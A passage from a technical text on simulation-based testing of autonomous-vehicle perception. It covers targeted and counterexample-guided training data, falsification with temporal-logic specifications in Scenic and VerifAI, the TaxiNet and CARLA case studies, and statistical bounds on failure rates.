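| Matrix | Precision | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Matrix | Recall | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |

The ranges for precision on overlapping cars touch, but they describe single runs, not the averages. If ± stands for the standard deviation, the difference of 6.1 points has a standard error of

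√((6.1² + 3.2²)/8) ≈ 2.4 points

and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 11.5 points. Precision therefore probably improved, but perhaps by very little. The change in recall could easily be chance. The evidence is firmer in AP, which Fremont and colleagues give in the appendix to the conference paper. On overlapping cars, it rose from 61.7 ± 2.2 to 65.8 ± 1.2, an improvement of about 2 to 6 points.

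By the same calculation, "no loss" on ordinary scenes could still mean a fall of up to about 3 points in precision or up to about 1 point in AP on the Matrix test set.

The choice of baseline also leaves open the possibility that the detector improved because it had seen images of the same general type as the overlapping-car test set, whether or not the cars in them overlapped. The 250 new images came from the same program as that test set, and images in both sets contain exactly two cars, while Matrix images can contain many. Replacing 250 Matrix images with generic two-car images would have tested this explanation.

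A second experiment in the conference paper's appendix comes closer to that test. Fremont and colleagues replaced the Matrix images with 1,000 images from the generic two-car program, so the ordinary and targeted images differed mainly in how much the cars overlapped. They kept the total at 1,000, tried four mixtures with eight runs each, and tested on 400 images of each kind:

| Share of targeted images | Overlapping cars: precision | Overlapping cars: recall | Generic: precision | Generic: recall |
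|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6 ± 1.1 | 82.1 ± 1.4 | 96.5 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 0.5 |
| 10% | 93.9 ± 2.5 | 86.9 ± 1.7 | 95.3 ± 2.1 | 96.2 ± 0.5 |
| 20% | 96.2 ± 0.5 | 89.7 ± 1.4 | 96.5 ± 0.7 | 96.0 ± 0.6 |
| 30% | 96.0 ± 1.6 | 90.1 ± 1.8 | 96.5 ± 0.9 | 96.5 ± 0.6 |

With 20% targeted images, the detector missed about 82 of the 800 cars in the overlapping test set, compared with 143 before. This evidence is much stronger than that from the Matrix experiment, because the 7.6-point gain in recall is more than ten times its standard error. Recall improved most here, while precision improved most in the Matrix experiment, although Fremont and colleagues describe the two outcomes as the same. The benefit of targeted images thus depends on what the detector already learns from the ordinary images.

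All the test images came from the same game, so neither experiment shows whether the detector became better at finding partly hidden cars in real photographs.

### Feeding failures into the next training set

An engineer had to guess that overlapping cars would be hard. Counterexample-guided augmentation removes the guess by searching for images on which the current detector fails. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, use this loop:

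1. Pick the settings for an image, such as the background, car models, positions and brightness.
2. Render the image and run the detector on it.
3. If precision or recall on the image is below 0.75, keep it as a counterexample and record its settings in an "error table".
4. When there are enough counterexamples, add them to the training set and retrain.

The researchers used a simple generator that pastes one to three cars onto a photograph of a road. SqueezeDet, trained on 1,500 such images, reached about 98% precision and recall on 750 ordinary test images, yet the loop still found plenty of failures. On a separate test set of failures, averaged over five experiments, the results were:

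| Training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1,500 images | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| With cropped, flipped and blurred copies | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| With 750 random counterexamples | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| With 750 evenly spread counterexamples | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| With 250 images based on the error table | 76.6% | 88.1% |

The even-spreading method gave the best scores but took 92 seconds per counterexample, compared with 30 for random search. At those rates, generating 1,500 counterexamples, half for training and half for testing, takes about 38 hours instead of 12.5.

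The error table made the search more efficient. It showed which settings varied most among the failures and which combinations recurred, and the researchers used this to narrow the search. They then found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 by uniform random search. The table's explanations warrant more caution. One explanation, "The model does not detect white cars driving away from us in forest roads," rests on a combination that appeared 13 times among 500 failures. Without knowing how often it appeared among the successes, nobody can tell whether it was a cause.

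Part of the gain probably comes from selection, as with the nine variants of one failing image, because the test set contains only images the original network failed on. The training set also grew by half, so 65 passes through it meant more training. Retraining with 750 new ordinary images would show how much of the gain came from choosing failures for training.

Dreossi and colleagues repeated the loop and added counterexamples equal to 8%, 17%, 35% or 50% of the training set. The search for failures took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. They stopped the fourth search after more than 50 hours. They treat the rising search time as an informal sign of growing assurance, though that assurance covers only images their generator can produce. Scores on the ordinary test set rose slightly, but progress on old failures was uneven. Precision on the first round's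 failures fell from 86.5% for the best second-round network to 83.8% for the best third-round network. A team should therefore keep the failure set from every round and test each new network on all of them.

The VerifAI toolkit includes this loop. According to *VERIFAI* (2019), users can select images from the error table at random, select those most similar to one another, or generate new ones from the pattern of the failures. Adding raw failures also changes the training distribution in ways that nobody has written down. If night scenes make up 20% of 1,500 training images and 60% of 750 added counterexamples, their share rises to 33%. Writing a scenario around the failures, as with the single car detected as three, lets the author control that share.

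### Setting the share of targeted scenes

With a fixed budget, the share of targeted scenes is a setting that the team can measure. The following procedure extends the design of the two-car experiment:

1. Fix the total number of images, the number of training steps and the largest acceptable loss on ordinary scenes.
2. Set aside test images from four sources: the targeted program, the untargeted program, a variant of the targeted program with different ranges, and real photographs. The real set should include some examples of the hard case. Use half of each set for choosing the share, and lock the other half away.
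3. Train with targeted shares of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30%, several times each. For a total of 5,000 images, that means replacing 0, 250, 500, 1,000 or 1,500.
4. As a control, replace the same number of images with new ones from an untargeted program that uses the same simulator and the same number of cars.
5. Choose the smallest share beyond which the hard case stops improving noticeably, provided that neither the untargeted set nor the real set shows more than the acceptable loss.
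6. Retrain at that share and test once on the locked halves.

The team would choose 20% based on the two-car experiment, because going to 30% added only 0.4 points of recall, well within the variation between runs.

The total share of hard scenes is larger than the targeted share because the ordinary program also produces some. If hard scenes make up a share h of the ordinary program's images, and t is the targeted share of the training set, the total is t + (1 − t)h. With h = 2% and t = 5%, hard scenes make up 6.9% of the training set, or 345 of 5,000 images, compared with 100 without targeted scenes.

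The rule for the size of a test set, 16 × s²/d², also gives the number of training runs needed for each share, where s is now the standard deviation between runs. Detecting a 2-point difference in recall takes 8 runs with the 1.4-point spread of the two-car experiment. Detecting a 3-point difference in precision takes 66 runs with the 6.1-point spread of the Matrix experiment, which is more than most teams could do. Using a less variable measure, such as AP, can save more computing time than using a smaller training set.

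The acceptable loss should reflect how often each kind of scene occurs in service. Suppose 5% of real scenes contain heavily overlapping cars, and these scenes have as many cars on average as the others. A gain of 8 points on them then balances a loss of 0.05 × 8/0.95, or about 0.4 points, on the rest. A loss that small is hard to detect. The team may accept a larger one if missing a hidden car is more dangerous than missing a car in plain view, but it should set the limit before it sees the scores.

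### Signs of a bad mixture

If the score rises on the targeted program's test set but not on the variant's, the detector has learned something specific to the program. In the overlapping-cars program, the second car is always 4 to 10 m beyond the first. If the first is 10 m from the camera, the second looks between 50% and 71% as large, and the detector could learn to rely on that ratio. A variant with gaps of 10 to 20 m, or one with car models that the training set lacks, would reveal this. The remedy is usually to widen the ranges rather than add images from the same ones.

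The detector can also learn correlations that the scenario author never intended. If the targeted program fixes the time at noon and the generic one doesn't, hidden second cars will be more common in bright training images than in dark ones. The detector may then report extra cars on sunny days and miss hidden ones at night. Sampling the weather, time and map from the same distributions in both programs prevents this.

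If performance on ordinary scenes drops, precision may drop first. When many training images contain a half-hidden car, the network can start to report a hidden car wherever something such as a bin or signpost sticks out from behind a vehicle. Scenes with a single car and roadside clutter are a good test for this. If false boxes increase there, the team can reduce the share of targeted scenes or add scenes in which the object behind the car is not another car.

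If the detector improves on every synthetic set but not on real photographs, more scenes from the same simulator are unlikely to help. The team can check whether the real failures involve arrangements that its programs never produce, or familiar arrangements that look different in a photograph. New scenes with the missing arrangements can fix the first problem. Varying the rendering or adding a few hundred labelled real images is more promising for the second.

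## Searching for scenes that violate a formal specification

The tests described so far score a detector image by image. Once the detector is part of a vehicle, many of its errors do no harm, and the team needs to find those that lead to a crash or a near miss. Falsification searches for them in simulation, using a specification that software can check after every run. Engineers usually write this specification in temporal logic. Scenic programs also use temporal logic, but for a different purpose, and confusing the two can ruin a test.

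### Selecting runs and judging them

A requirement inside the program selects which runs the team gets. Vin and colleagues wanted image sequences of a junction in which buildings hide a crossing car until it is close, since these are the hardest for a perception system. One line is enough:

```
require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75
```

`until` means that the left-hand condition holds at every time step before the right-hand one becomes true. The car may therefore come into view at 74 m, at 20 m or not at all. The usual definition also requires the car to come within 75 m at some point.

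Scenic 2 offered only "always" and "eventually", so a rule such as "cars A and B enter the junction after car C" took eight lines of code. In Scenic 3 it reads:

```
require (carA not in intersection and carB not in intersection
         until carC in intersection)
```

Even here, the logic differs slightly from the English, because car A may enter at the same time step as car C.

A specification outside the program defines correct behavior for the system, such as "the distance between the ego and the crossing car is always more than 5 m". Scenic discards runs that break a requirement in the program, so the 5 m rule has to stay outside it, where a falsification tool can keep the runs that break the rule.

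Specifications are often written in metric temporal logic (MTL) or signal temporal logic (STL). MTL adds time limits, such as "within 10 seconds", to the operators of linear temporal logic. STL applies these time-limited operators to measured quantities, such as distance or speed.

### Robustness values

A formula in either logic is true or false for a given run, but software can also calculate how close the run came to the other result. This number is the robustness value ρ. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. Chang and colleagues give the standard rules for STL, which build the value up from the parts of the formula:

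| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| distance > 5 | distance − 5 |
| not A | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | The smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| always A | The smallest value of ρ(A) over time |
| eventually A | The largest value of ρ(A) over time |

Suppose the distance to the crossing car is 9 m, then 6.2 m, 3.8 m and 7.5 m. Subtracting the required 5 m gives 4, 1.2, −1.2 and 2.5 m. The smallest value is −1.2 m, so the run violates the specification by 1.2 m.

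A search needs this number because most early runs pass. If the cars stay at least 40 m apart in one run and 5.2 m apart in another, both runs pass, with robustness values of 35 and 0.2. The second value is close to zero, so a slightly faster car or a later green light might cause a violation. If the search used only pass/fail results, it could not rank these two runs and would have to find its first failure by chance.

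The formula determines how well robustness guides the search. Suppose the ego must also stay below 14 m/s, and in one run it comes within 6 m of the other car and reaches 13.5 m/s. The margins are 1 m and 0.5 m/s, so the smaller speed margin determines the robustness value. In kilometres per hour, the speed margin would be 1.8, and the distance margin would determine the value instead. The choice of units can therefore steer the search toward a different kind of failure.

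A robustness value can also stop changing when it should get worse. One rule in Chang and colleagues' benchmark requires a car to stay within the drivable area, and its natural measure is how much of the car lies outside. For a car 4.5 m long and 2 m wide, this reaches 9 m² as soon as the whole car has left the road, and stays there however far the car travels. Chang and colleagues therefore add the square of the distance to the drivable area. The score becomes 10 for a car 1 m away and 409 for a car 20 m away. (Their "violation score" has the opposite sign to robustness, so positive values are violations.)

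Robustness values are useful without a search too. Vin and colleagues tested their robot vacuum cleaner against the STL formula

F[0,300] (coverage > 1/3)

which means that within 300 seconds the robot must have cleaned more than a third of the room. If it manages only 28%, the robustness value is about −0.05. They ran 25 simulations for each number of toys on the floor. The average value fell as the number of toys rose, and with 16 toys, 44% of the runs violated the specification.

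### Specifications for perception alone

The 5 m rule covers the whole system. A detector can miss a distant car for half a second without causing a violation, and a bad planner can drive into a car that the detector found immediately. To look for perception errors directly, the team needs a specification of the detector's output.

STL is poorly suited to this because it describes a fixed set of signals, while the number of detected objects changes from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (2018) therefore added statements about every object in a frame and its identity, class and confidence. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) extended it to Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, which can also describe how boxes and regions overlap.

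Their leading example is a rule that a new object must get a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. They connect this rule to the fatal Uber accident in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Different sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not settle on one class for her, so the car could not predict her path. The same fault appears in a short KITTI sequence, where SqueezeDet changes a cyclist's label to pedestrian in the third frame. If the rule is too strict for a real detector, the team can relax it to require the right class in four frames out of five.

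Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a tool that checks rules of this kind while the detector runs. Two of the rules in the following table are theirs. The last column shows how a correct detector could break each one:

| Fault | Rule | Correct output that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flickering detections | An object with confidence above 0.8, away from the edges of the image, was also in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7 | A pedestrian steps out from behind a van |
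| Jumping boxes | An object's box shares at least 30% of its area with its box in the previous frame | A nearby car crosses quickly in front of a slow camera |
| Changing labels | An object keeps its class until it disappears | A cyclist gets off and pushes the bicycle |

Balakrishnan and colleagues applied their two rules to the YOLO detector and an object tracker in CARLA, with a cyclist crossing a dark road and a partly hidden pedestrian stepping into the street. Checking a frame with ten objects took less than a millisecond, fast enough for use in a moving car. They report this speed but not how often YOLO broke the rules.

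None of these rules needs labelled images, so a team can also apply them to recordings from real roads. The rules do need a tracker that recognises the same object in successive frames. If the tracker gives the cyclist a new identity when its label changes to pedestrian, the rule for changing labels misses the error because it compares labels only within a single identity.

Consistency is also a weak test of detection. A detector that never reports anything satisfies all three rules. To exclude it, the team needs a rule such as "the detector detects every car", which is surprisingly hard to make precise. Hekmatnejad and colleagues ask whether it should cover all objects within range of the laser scanner or all objects above a certain size in pixels. A usable version might read:

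*Every car within 50 m that is at least 25 pixels high and at least 30% visible has a box with an intersection over union of at least 0.5, no later than 0.2 seconds after it meets these conditions.*

Each of these numbers is a choice, and changing one can turn a pass into a failure. The word "car" is harder to specify because nobody has a formula that separates images of cars from all other images, which is why engineers train a network on examples. The rule therefore has to rely on a list of the cars in the scene. In simulation, this list comes from the simulator and contains its mistakes, such as missing labels for parked cars in CARLA's maps. A detector could miss every one of those unlabeled cars and still satisfy the rule.

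Because of these difficulties, many studies instead specify how the whole vehicle should behave and check whether perception errors contributed to its failures.

### The VerifAI loop

VerifAI, the toolkit that several earlier experiments used, automates the search. A Scenic program describes the surroundings, but its distribution is normally fixed, while a search has to change what it tries next. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, solved this by adding external parameters to Scenic, whose values come from VerifAI. Three lines from one of Chang and colleagues' programs combine both kinds of choice:

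```
param ADV_SPEED = VerifaiRange(7, 10)
param SAFETY_DIST = VerifaiRange(10, 20)
intersection = Uniform(*filter(lambda i: i.is4Way, network.intersections))
```

VerifAI chooses the other car's speed and the distance at which the ego brakes. Scenic still picks the junction at random.

Each round of the search has four steps:

1. **Sample.** VerifAI chooses values for the external parameters. Scenic draws the rest and checks the requirements. If it rejects the candidate, it returns a special value to VerifAI in place of a test result.
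2. **Simulate.** VerifAI sends the scene to the simulator, which runs the system under test and records what happens.
3. **Monitor.** VerifAI calculates the robustness value of the run and saves it in a table with the values that produced it.
4. **Update.** The sampler uses the result to decide which values to try next.

After the search, the team can use the table to plot robustness against each parameter and see where the failures lie. According to *VERIFAI*, the toolkit also supports parameter synthesis, which searches for system settings that work well instead of environmental conditions that cause failures.

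### Choosing the next test

VerifAI's samplers differ mainly in how they use the result in step 4. The random sampler ignores it, as does the Halton sampler, which spreads its values evenly over the range. The cross-entropy sampler divides each parameter's range into buckets and gives more probability to the buckets that have produced failures.

The cross-entropy sampler can settle on the first cluster of failures it finds and miss the others. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, introduced a bandit sampler to prevent this. Its name comes from the problem of a gambler with several slot machines, who must divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might pay better. The sampler gives each bucket j the score

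Qⱼ = μⱼ + √(2 ln t / Tⱼ)

where μⱼ is the share of runs in the bucket that failed, Tⱼ is the number of runs in it, and t is the number of runs so far. It tries the bucket with the highest score.

Suppose that after 100 runs, bucket A has had 40 runs and 20 failures, while bucket B has had 4 runs and no failures. A scores 0.5 + 0.48 = 0.98 and B scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the sampler tries B next. If six more runs in B produce no failure, B's score falls to 0.97 and the sampler returns to A.

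Viswanadha and colleagues compared three samplers on seven scenarios based on a US government list of situations that lead to crashes. Each search lasted 30 minutes in CARLA, and the centres of the ego and the other vehicles had to stay at least 5 m apart:

| Sampler | Uses earlier results | Failures found | Spread of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halton | No | Fewest | Even |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | Most | Concentrated |
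| Bandit | Yes | Slightly fewer than cross-entropy | In between |

Not all of these failures are dangerous. For example, two cars passing each other in neighbouring 3.5 m wide lanes violate the specification because their centres are about 3.5 m apart.

The cross-entropy and bandit samplers also treat each parameter separately, so they can miss failures that depend on a combination of parameters. Suppose the system fails only when the other car is either slow and near or fast and far. If all four combinations are equally common, half the runs in each of the buckets "slow", "fast", "near" and "far" fail, which gives the samplers no basis for favoring any bucket.

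Running several simulations at once brought a more predictable gain than changing the sampler. A single run can take a minute or more, so simulation time determines how long the search takes. With five simulations in parallel, Viswanadha and colleagues completed 2.7 to 5.0 times as many runs in the same 30 minutes, depending on the scenario.

### The taxiing aircraft

The most complete published example of falsification with Scenic is the 2020 study of TaxiNet, Boeing's taxiing system. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without describing its training images, so they could not guess its weak points from gaps in the data.

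Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Many test runs started up to 8 m away from it, so the researchers used a weaker MTL formula. Within 10 seconds, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 m and then stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds. By the rules for "eventually" and "always", the robustness value is

ρ = 1.5 − (largest distance from the centreline between 10 and 30 seconds)

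The program sampled the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the clouds and rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. Random sampling was enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft satisfied the formula only 55.2% of the time, and it left the runway in 9.1% of the runs.

Plots of the results revealed several weaknesses:

- TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim.
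- In clear weather, its performance rose and fell through the afternoon.
- Between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, it steered the aircraft off the runway altogether, with robustness values near −30. Another runway crosses there, and the markings disappear.

The afternoon failures came from the aircraft's shadow, which later set off the runway monitor too. The shadow enters the image shortly after noon and moves across it. To confirm the cause, the researchers reran the clear-weather scenario in the simulator with shadows switched off and nothing else changed, and the fluctuations disappeared.

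The researchers then repeated the failed runs with the aircraft's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, to find which component had caused the failures. The controller satisfied the formula every time, so all the failures came from perception. With this test, a team can find errors in a vehicle's detector using a specification for the whole vehicle.

For retraining, they kept the size of the training set constant and changed only where the images came from:

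| Training images | Runs that satisfied the formula | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random draws from the general program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread draws from the same program | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the original images with a varied set, which needed no knowledge of the failures. The targeted set helped at the crossing, where the aircraft now rarely left the runway but still strayed several metres. Elsewhere on the runway, the targeted set did worse than the two general sets.

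Adding failures to an existing training set worked less well. Fremont and colleagues added 20% more images to the training set of the network in the second row of the table and continued training. With more general images, the success rate rose from 82% to 85%. With images from the failures that the cross-entropy sampler had found, it stayed at 82%, and with images of the crossing alone it fell to 73%. In the overlapping-cars experiment, by contrast, targeted images did not measurably reduce performance on ordinary scenes. Training on a crossing without markings may make the network rely less on the cues it needs on the rest of the runway.

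Even the best version failed in 14% of runs, which the researchers call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. They note that TaxiNet is a simple prototype that Boeing never intended to deploy.

What a search finds depends heavily on its parameters. The researchers originally varied the position and appearance of a tyre mark on the runway, but removed it because its effect was negligible. The same group's later study traced failures of TaxiNet to a long stretch of skid marks, for which a single artificial mark was evidently a poor substitute.

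### The driving agent in CARLA

Fremont and colleagues also searched for failures of a driving agent that comes with CARLA. The agent has a planner and a controller but no perception component, so the study tests the search method rather than a detector. In the scenario, the agent is about to turn right at a junction when its light turns green, and a crossing car runs the red light. The specification requires the two cars to always stay more than 5 m apart.

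The program varied the junction, the speed of the crossing car (5 to 12 m/s) and the distance between the cars at which the light changed. In 2,000 simulations on each of two maps, the agent violated the specification in about 21% of runs in Town05 and 17% in Town03.

The distance at which the light changed mattered most. The preprint gives its range as 10 to 20 m but places most failures between 15 and 25 m. The journal version gives the range as 10 to 30 m, which fits the results, so anyone who repeats the experiment from the preprint would test a narrower range of distances.

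The range of distances has a large effect on the failure rate. If all the failures occurred between 15 and 25 m, which is half of the corrected range, the agent failed in about 42% of the Town05 runs at those distances. A program limited to them would produce twice the failure rate of the full range for the same agent.

Some junctions were much harder than others. The agent failed most often where the roads had four lanes and the turn had a radius of about 6.5 m. The researchers tested such junctions again and found that the two cars often merged into the same lane at the same time. They could identify this cause because the program recorded the junction used in each run.

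### Several rules at once

A real vehicle has many rules to follow and sometimes cannot follow them all. For example, a car may have to cross a lane marking to avoid hitting a fallen scooter rider. Joining the rules with "and" treats crossing the marking and hitting the rider as equivalent violations. Researchers therefore use a rulebook, a graph that shows which rules take priority over others and may leave some pairs unranked.

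During a search, one run counts as worse than another if, for every rule on which it did better, it did worse on a more important one. Suppose avoiding collisions ranks above keeping to the speed limit. A run with robustness values of −0.5 for collisions and 3 for speed is worse than a run with 2 for collisions and −4 for speed. Without the ranking, neither would count as worse, and the search would keep both.

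Viswanadha and colleagues tested this at a junction with five other vehicles and one rule for each, to stay 5 m away from it. They looked for single runs that broke as many of the five rules as possible:

| Search | One simulation at a time | Five at once |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit sampler, ranked rules | 4 of 5 rules broken | 5 of 5 |
| Bandit sampler, unranked rules | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

When the researchers merged the five rules into one, so that a run failed only if it broke all five, the cross-entropy sampler found no failures. A run that broke four rules did not count as progress, so the sampler could not build on it. The bandit sampler kept the worst runs so far and searched for others that broke more rules.

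ScenicRules, the 2026 benchmark by Chang and colleagues, applies the idea to 19 driving rules. It ranks rules about collisions highest, followed by rules about staying on the correct part of the road, with rules about comfort last. A user can reorder whole groups, for example to let an ambulance drive against the traffic. Each rule has the weight 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules below it, and a run's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it broke. With four rules in strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking the other three together.

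Chang and colleagues compared the ranking with human judgements about which of two driving paths was better. The ranking agreed with the majority in about 81% of cases, close to the median human judge's 84%. It also depended on how a rule was worded. "Stay on the correct side of the road" can apply to the whole car or only to its centre, and switching to the centre changed the preferred path in 69 pairs.

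The researchers then tested two driving agents in the MetaDrive simulator, with 30 runs for each scenario and the bandit sampler. One agent follows a planned path by fixed rules, and the other learned to drive by trial and error. The error values below range from 0 (no rule broken) to 1 (all rules broken):

| Scenarios | Fixed rules: average error | Fixed rules: runs with a violation | Learned: average error | Learned: runs with a violation |
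|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 common, vehicles only | 0.127 | 76.6% | 0.134 | 96.9% |
| 100 common, with a pedestrian | 0.124 | 86.4% | 0.161 | 97.7% |
| Near-accidents, vehicles only | 0.470 | 99.3% | 0.252 | 96.5% |
| Near-accidents, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 98.0% | 0.105 | 92.7% |

The near-accidents come from 27 collision reports that companies filed in California. The learned agent did slightly worse in common traffic but much better in near-accidents. A run counts as a violation if it breaks any rule, even a minor one, so a high percentage does not necessarily mean serious failures. The error values are more informative because they reflect which rules the agent broke.

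### Reading the result of a search

The failure rates for ScenicRules also depend on the sampler, which was steered toward violations. Such a sampler produces dangerous conditions more often than sampling directly from the program would, so its failure count does not estimate how often the system fails.

The taxiing study shows how large the difference can be. The general program starts 10% of runs between 1,400 and 1,600 m along the runway. After about 1,200 runs on a retrained network, the cross-entropy sampler had raised this share to about 79%. Suppose the aircraft fails in 60% of runs that start there and in 10% of all others. Then

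failure rate under the program = 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 10% = 15%

failure rate under the steered sampler = 0.79 × 60% + 0.21 × 10% ≈ 50%

If the team has recorded the sampler's probabilities, it can correct for them by weighting each run. Otherwise it has to draw fresh runs from the scenario program, which is also the simplest way to bound the failure probability. The original TaxiNet's 55.2% success rate comes from random draws, so it is a fair estimate for that scenario program, though not for real airports.

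A search that finds no violations is harder to interpret. The system may be safe under the conditions the program describes. It may also have failures outside the program's ranges, or failures that the specification is too weak to catch, as with the detector that reports nothing.

The search may also have missed failures that it could have found. TaxiNet performed about equally well along the whole runway except near the crossing, so robustness values from elsewhere could not guide a sampler to that stretch, and it had to land there by chance. The stretch covers 150 m of the 2,000 m, or 7.5%, so 30 random starting points would all miss it with probability 0.925³⁰, or about 10%.

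A team can test the search by running it on a system with a known fault, such as an older version of the network. If the search doesn't find that fault in as many runs as the team used on the new version, then finding no faults in the new version is weak evidence that it has none.

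## From sampled scenes to a bound on failure probability

A team can use random runs of the scenario program to bound how often its system fails, for example "at least 99% of runs succeed, with 95% confidence". Computer scientists call this method statistical model checking. A search that finds no violations doesn't provide such a bound.

The bound applies only to the program, simulator, system and specification that the team used, and each run has to be an independent draw. Scenic's rejection sampling produces independent scenes, but a sampler that searches for failures doesn't. Frames from the same video aren't independent either, so 30 runs of 100 frames count as 30 tests, not 3,000. If the team retrains its network, it has to restart the count.

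### Clean runs and runs with failures

Let p be the unknown probability that the system passes a run. It passes n independent runs in a row with probability pⁿ. If all n runs have passed, very low values of p are implausible, and the team can rule out every value for which pⁿ is below 1 − c, where c is the confidence it wants. The smallest remaining value is the bound:

p ≥ (1 − c)^(1/n)

If 1,000 runs finish without a failure, the 95% lower confidence bound on the probability of success is 0.05^(1/1000), or 99.7%. Reaching a bound of 99.9% requires 2,995 runs without a failure, which take about 25 hours at 30 seconds each. Thirty such runs give a bound of only 90.5%.

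For large n, the highest failure rate the team can't rule out is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% therefore takes 2.3 times as many runs, while showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

The Clopper-Pearson bound extends this reasoning to tests with failures. If k of n runs passed, it is the lowest p for which the chance of k or more passes is at least 1 − c. In Python, one function from the SciPy library calculates it:

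```
from scipy.stats import beta
bound = beta.ppf(1 - c, k, n - k + 1)
```

For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the results are:

| Failures | Observed success rate | Bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.70% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.53% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 98.95% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 98.31% |

One failure raises the number of runs needed for a bound of 99.9% from 2,995 to 4,742.

These bounds are one-sided, which suits a team that only wants to know how bad the system could be. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% risk of error between its two ends, so after 1,000 runs without a failure, its lower limit on the success rate is 99.63% instead of 99.70%.

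### Shortcuts that overstate safety

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, based on the normal distribution:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n)

After five clean runs, the observed success rate is 1 and the margin is zero, so the formula implies that the system never fails. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, class this interval and several related ones as unsound, meaning that they can be wrong more often than their stated confidence allows. The paper recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval instead. The Okamoto bound, another common method, is sound but needs 18,445 runs to estimate a probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, while Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701.

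A sound formula can still give unsound results if the team keeps testing until the interval is narrow enough. Intervals are narrowest when the observed rate is close to 0% or 100%, so a lucky series of passes can end the test while the estimated pass rate is still too high. Budde and colleagues surveyed statistical model checking tools and found ten that let users set the precision in advance, but only two of these used a sound method for this by default.

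Repeating a failed test causes a similar problem. If the true success rate is 99.7%, a set of 1,000 runs has about a 5% chance of containing no failures. A team that changes nothing and tries up to ten sets has a 40% chance of getting one without failures. The team should choose the number of runs beforehand and report all of them. If it only needs to know whether the success rate is above some threshold, it can use the sequential probability ratio test, which allows it to stop early but may give wrong answers when the rate is very close to the threshold.

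### The same system under different weather

The bound also depends on how often the program produces each condition. Suppose a detector fails in 1% of dry scenes and 10% of rainy ones. If 10% of scenes are rainy, the overall failure rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

If 40% are rainy, it is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%

An ODD that permits rain without specifying how often it occurs is consistent with either figure, so anyone who reports a bound should also report the weather distribution of the finished scenes.

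A team that doesn't know how often it rains can publish separate bounds for rainy and dry conditions. Readers can combine these with their own figures for how often it rains. For both bounds to hold with 95% confidence, the team can calculate each at 97.5%.

### Reweighting old runs

A team with results for 10% rain may not need new simulations to estimate the failure rate for 40% rain. It can give each old run a weight

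w(s) = p(s)/q(s)

where q(s) is the probability of scene s under the old program and p(s) its probability under the new one. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The same weights correct the results of a sampler that steered towards failures.

Suppose 1,000 old runs contain 900 dry scenes with 9 failures and 100 rainy scenes with 10 failures. Each dry run gets the weight 0.6/0.9 = 0.67, and each rainy run gets 0.4/0.1 = 4. The new estimate is

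(9 × 0.67 + 10 × 4)/1,000 = 4.6%

This is correct, but less certain than it looks, because 100 rainy runs now carry 40% of the total weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here it is 500, so for many purposes the 1,000 old runs are worth about 500 new ones.

Reweighting becomes unreliable when the old program rarely produced the scenes that matter. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs were rainy, each would have a weight of 40. One more or one fewer failure among them would change the estimate by four percentage points, and the effective sample size would be about 61. If the old program never produced rain, reweighting could not make up for the missing results.

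The weights also correct only the features they include. If rain always fell at noon in the old scenes but often falls at night in the new ones, weights based on rain alone give the wrong answer. With continuous features such as distance and speed, the team may have to estimate the two probability densities, which gets harder as the number of features grows.

Clopper-Pearson doesn't apply to the weighted estimate either, because it expects every run to count as exactly 0 or 1. Methods for general bounded quantities exist, but they can be very cautious. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, gives a margin of

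largest weight × √(ln(2/(1 − c)) / (2n))

With a largest weight of 4 and 95% confidence, that is 17 percentage points. Budde and colleagues instead recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, whose interval is never wider than Hoeffding's and at best half as wide.

In this simple case, the team can get a tighter bound by treating dry and rainy scenes separately. At 97.5% confidence each, the failure rate is at most about 1.9% in dry scenes and 17.6% in rainy ones. The total for 40% rain is then at most 0.6 × 1.9% + 0.4 × 17.6%, or about 8.2%. This is still looser than the bound of about 5.8% from a fresh set of 1,000 runs with 46 failures, because the team has few rainy runs.

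### Dividing the system into contracts

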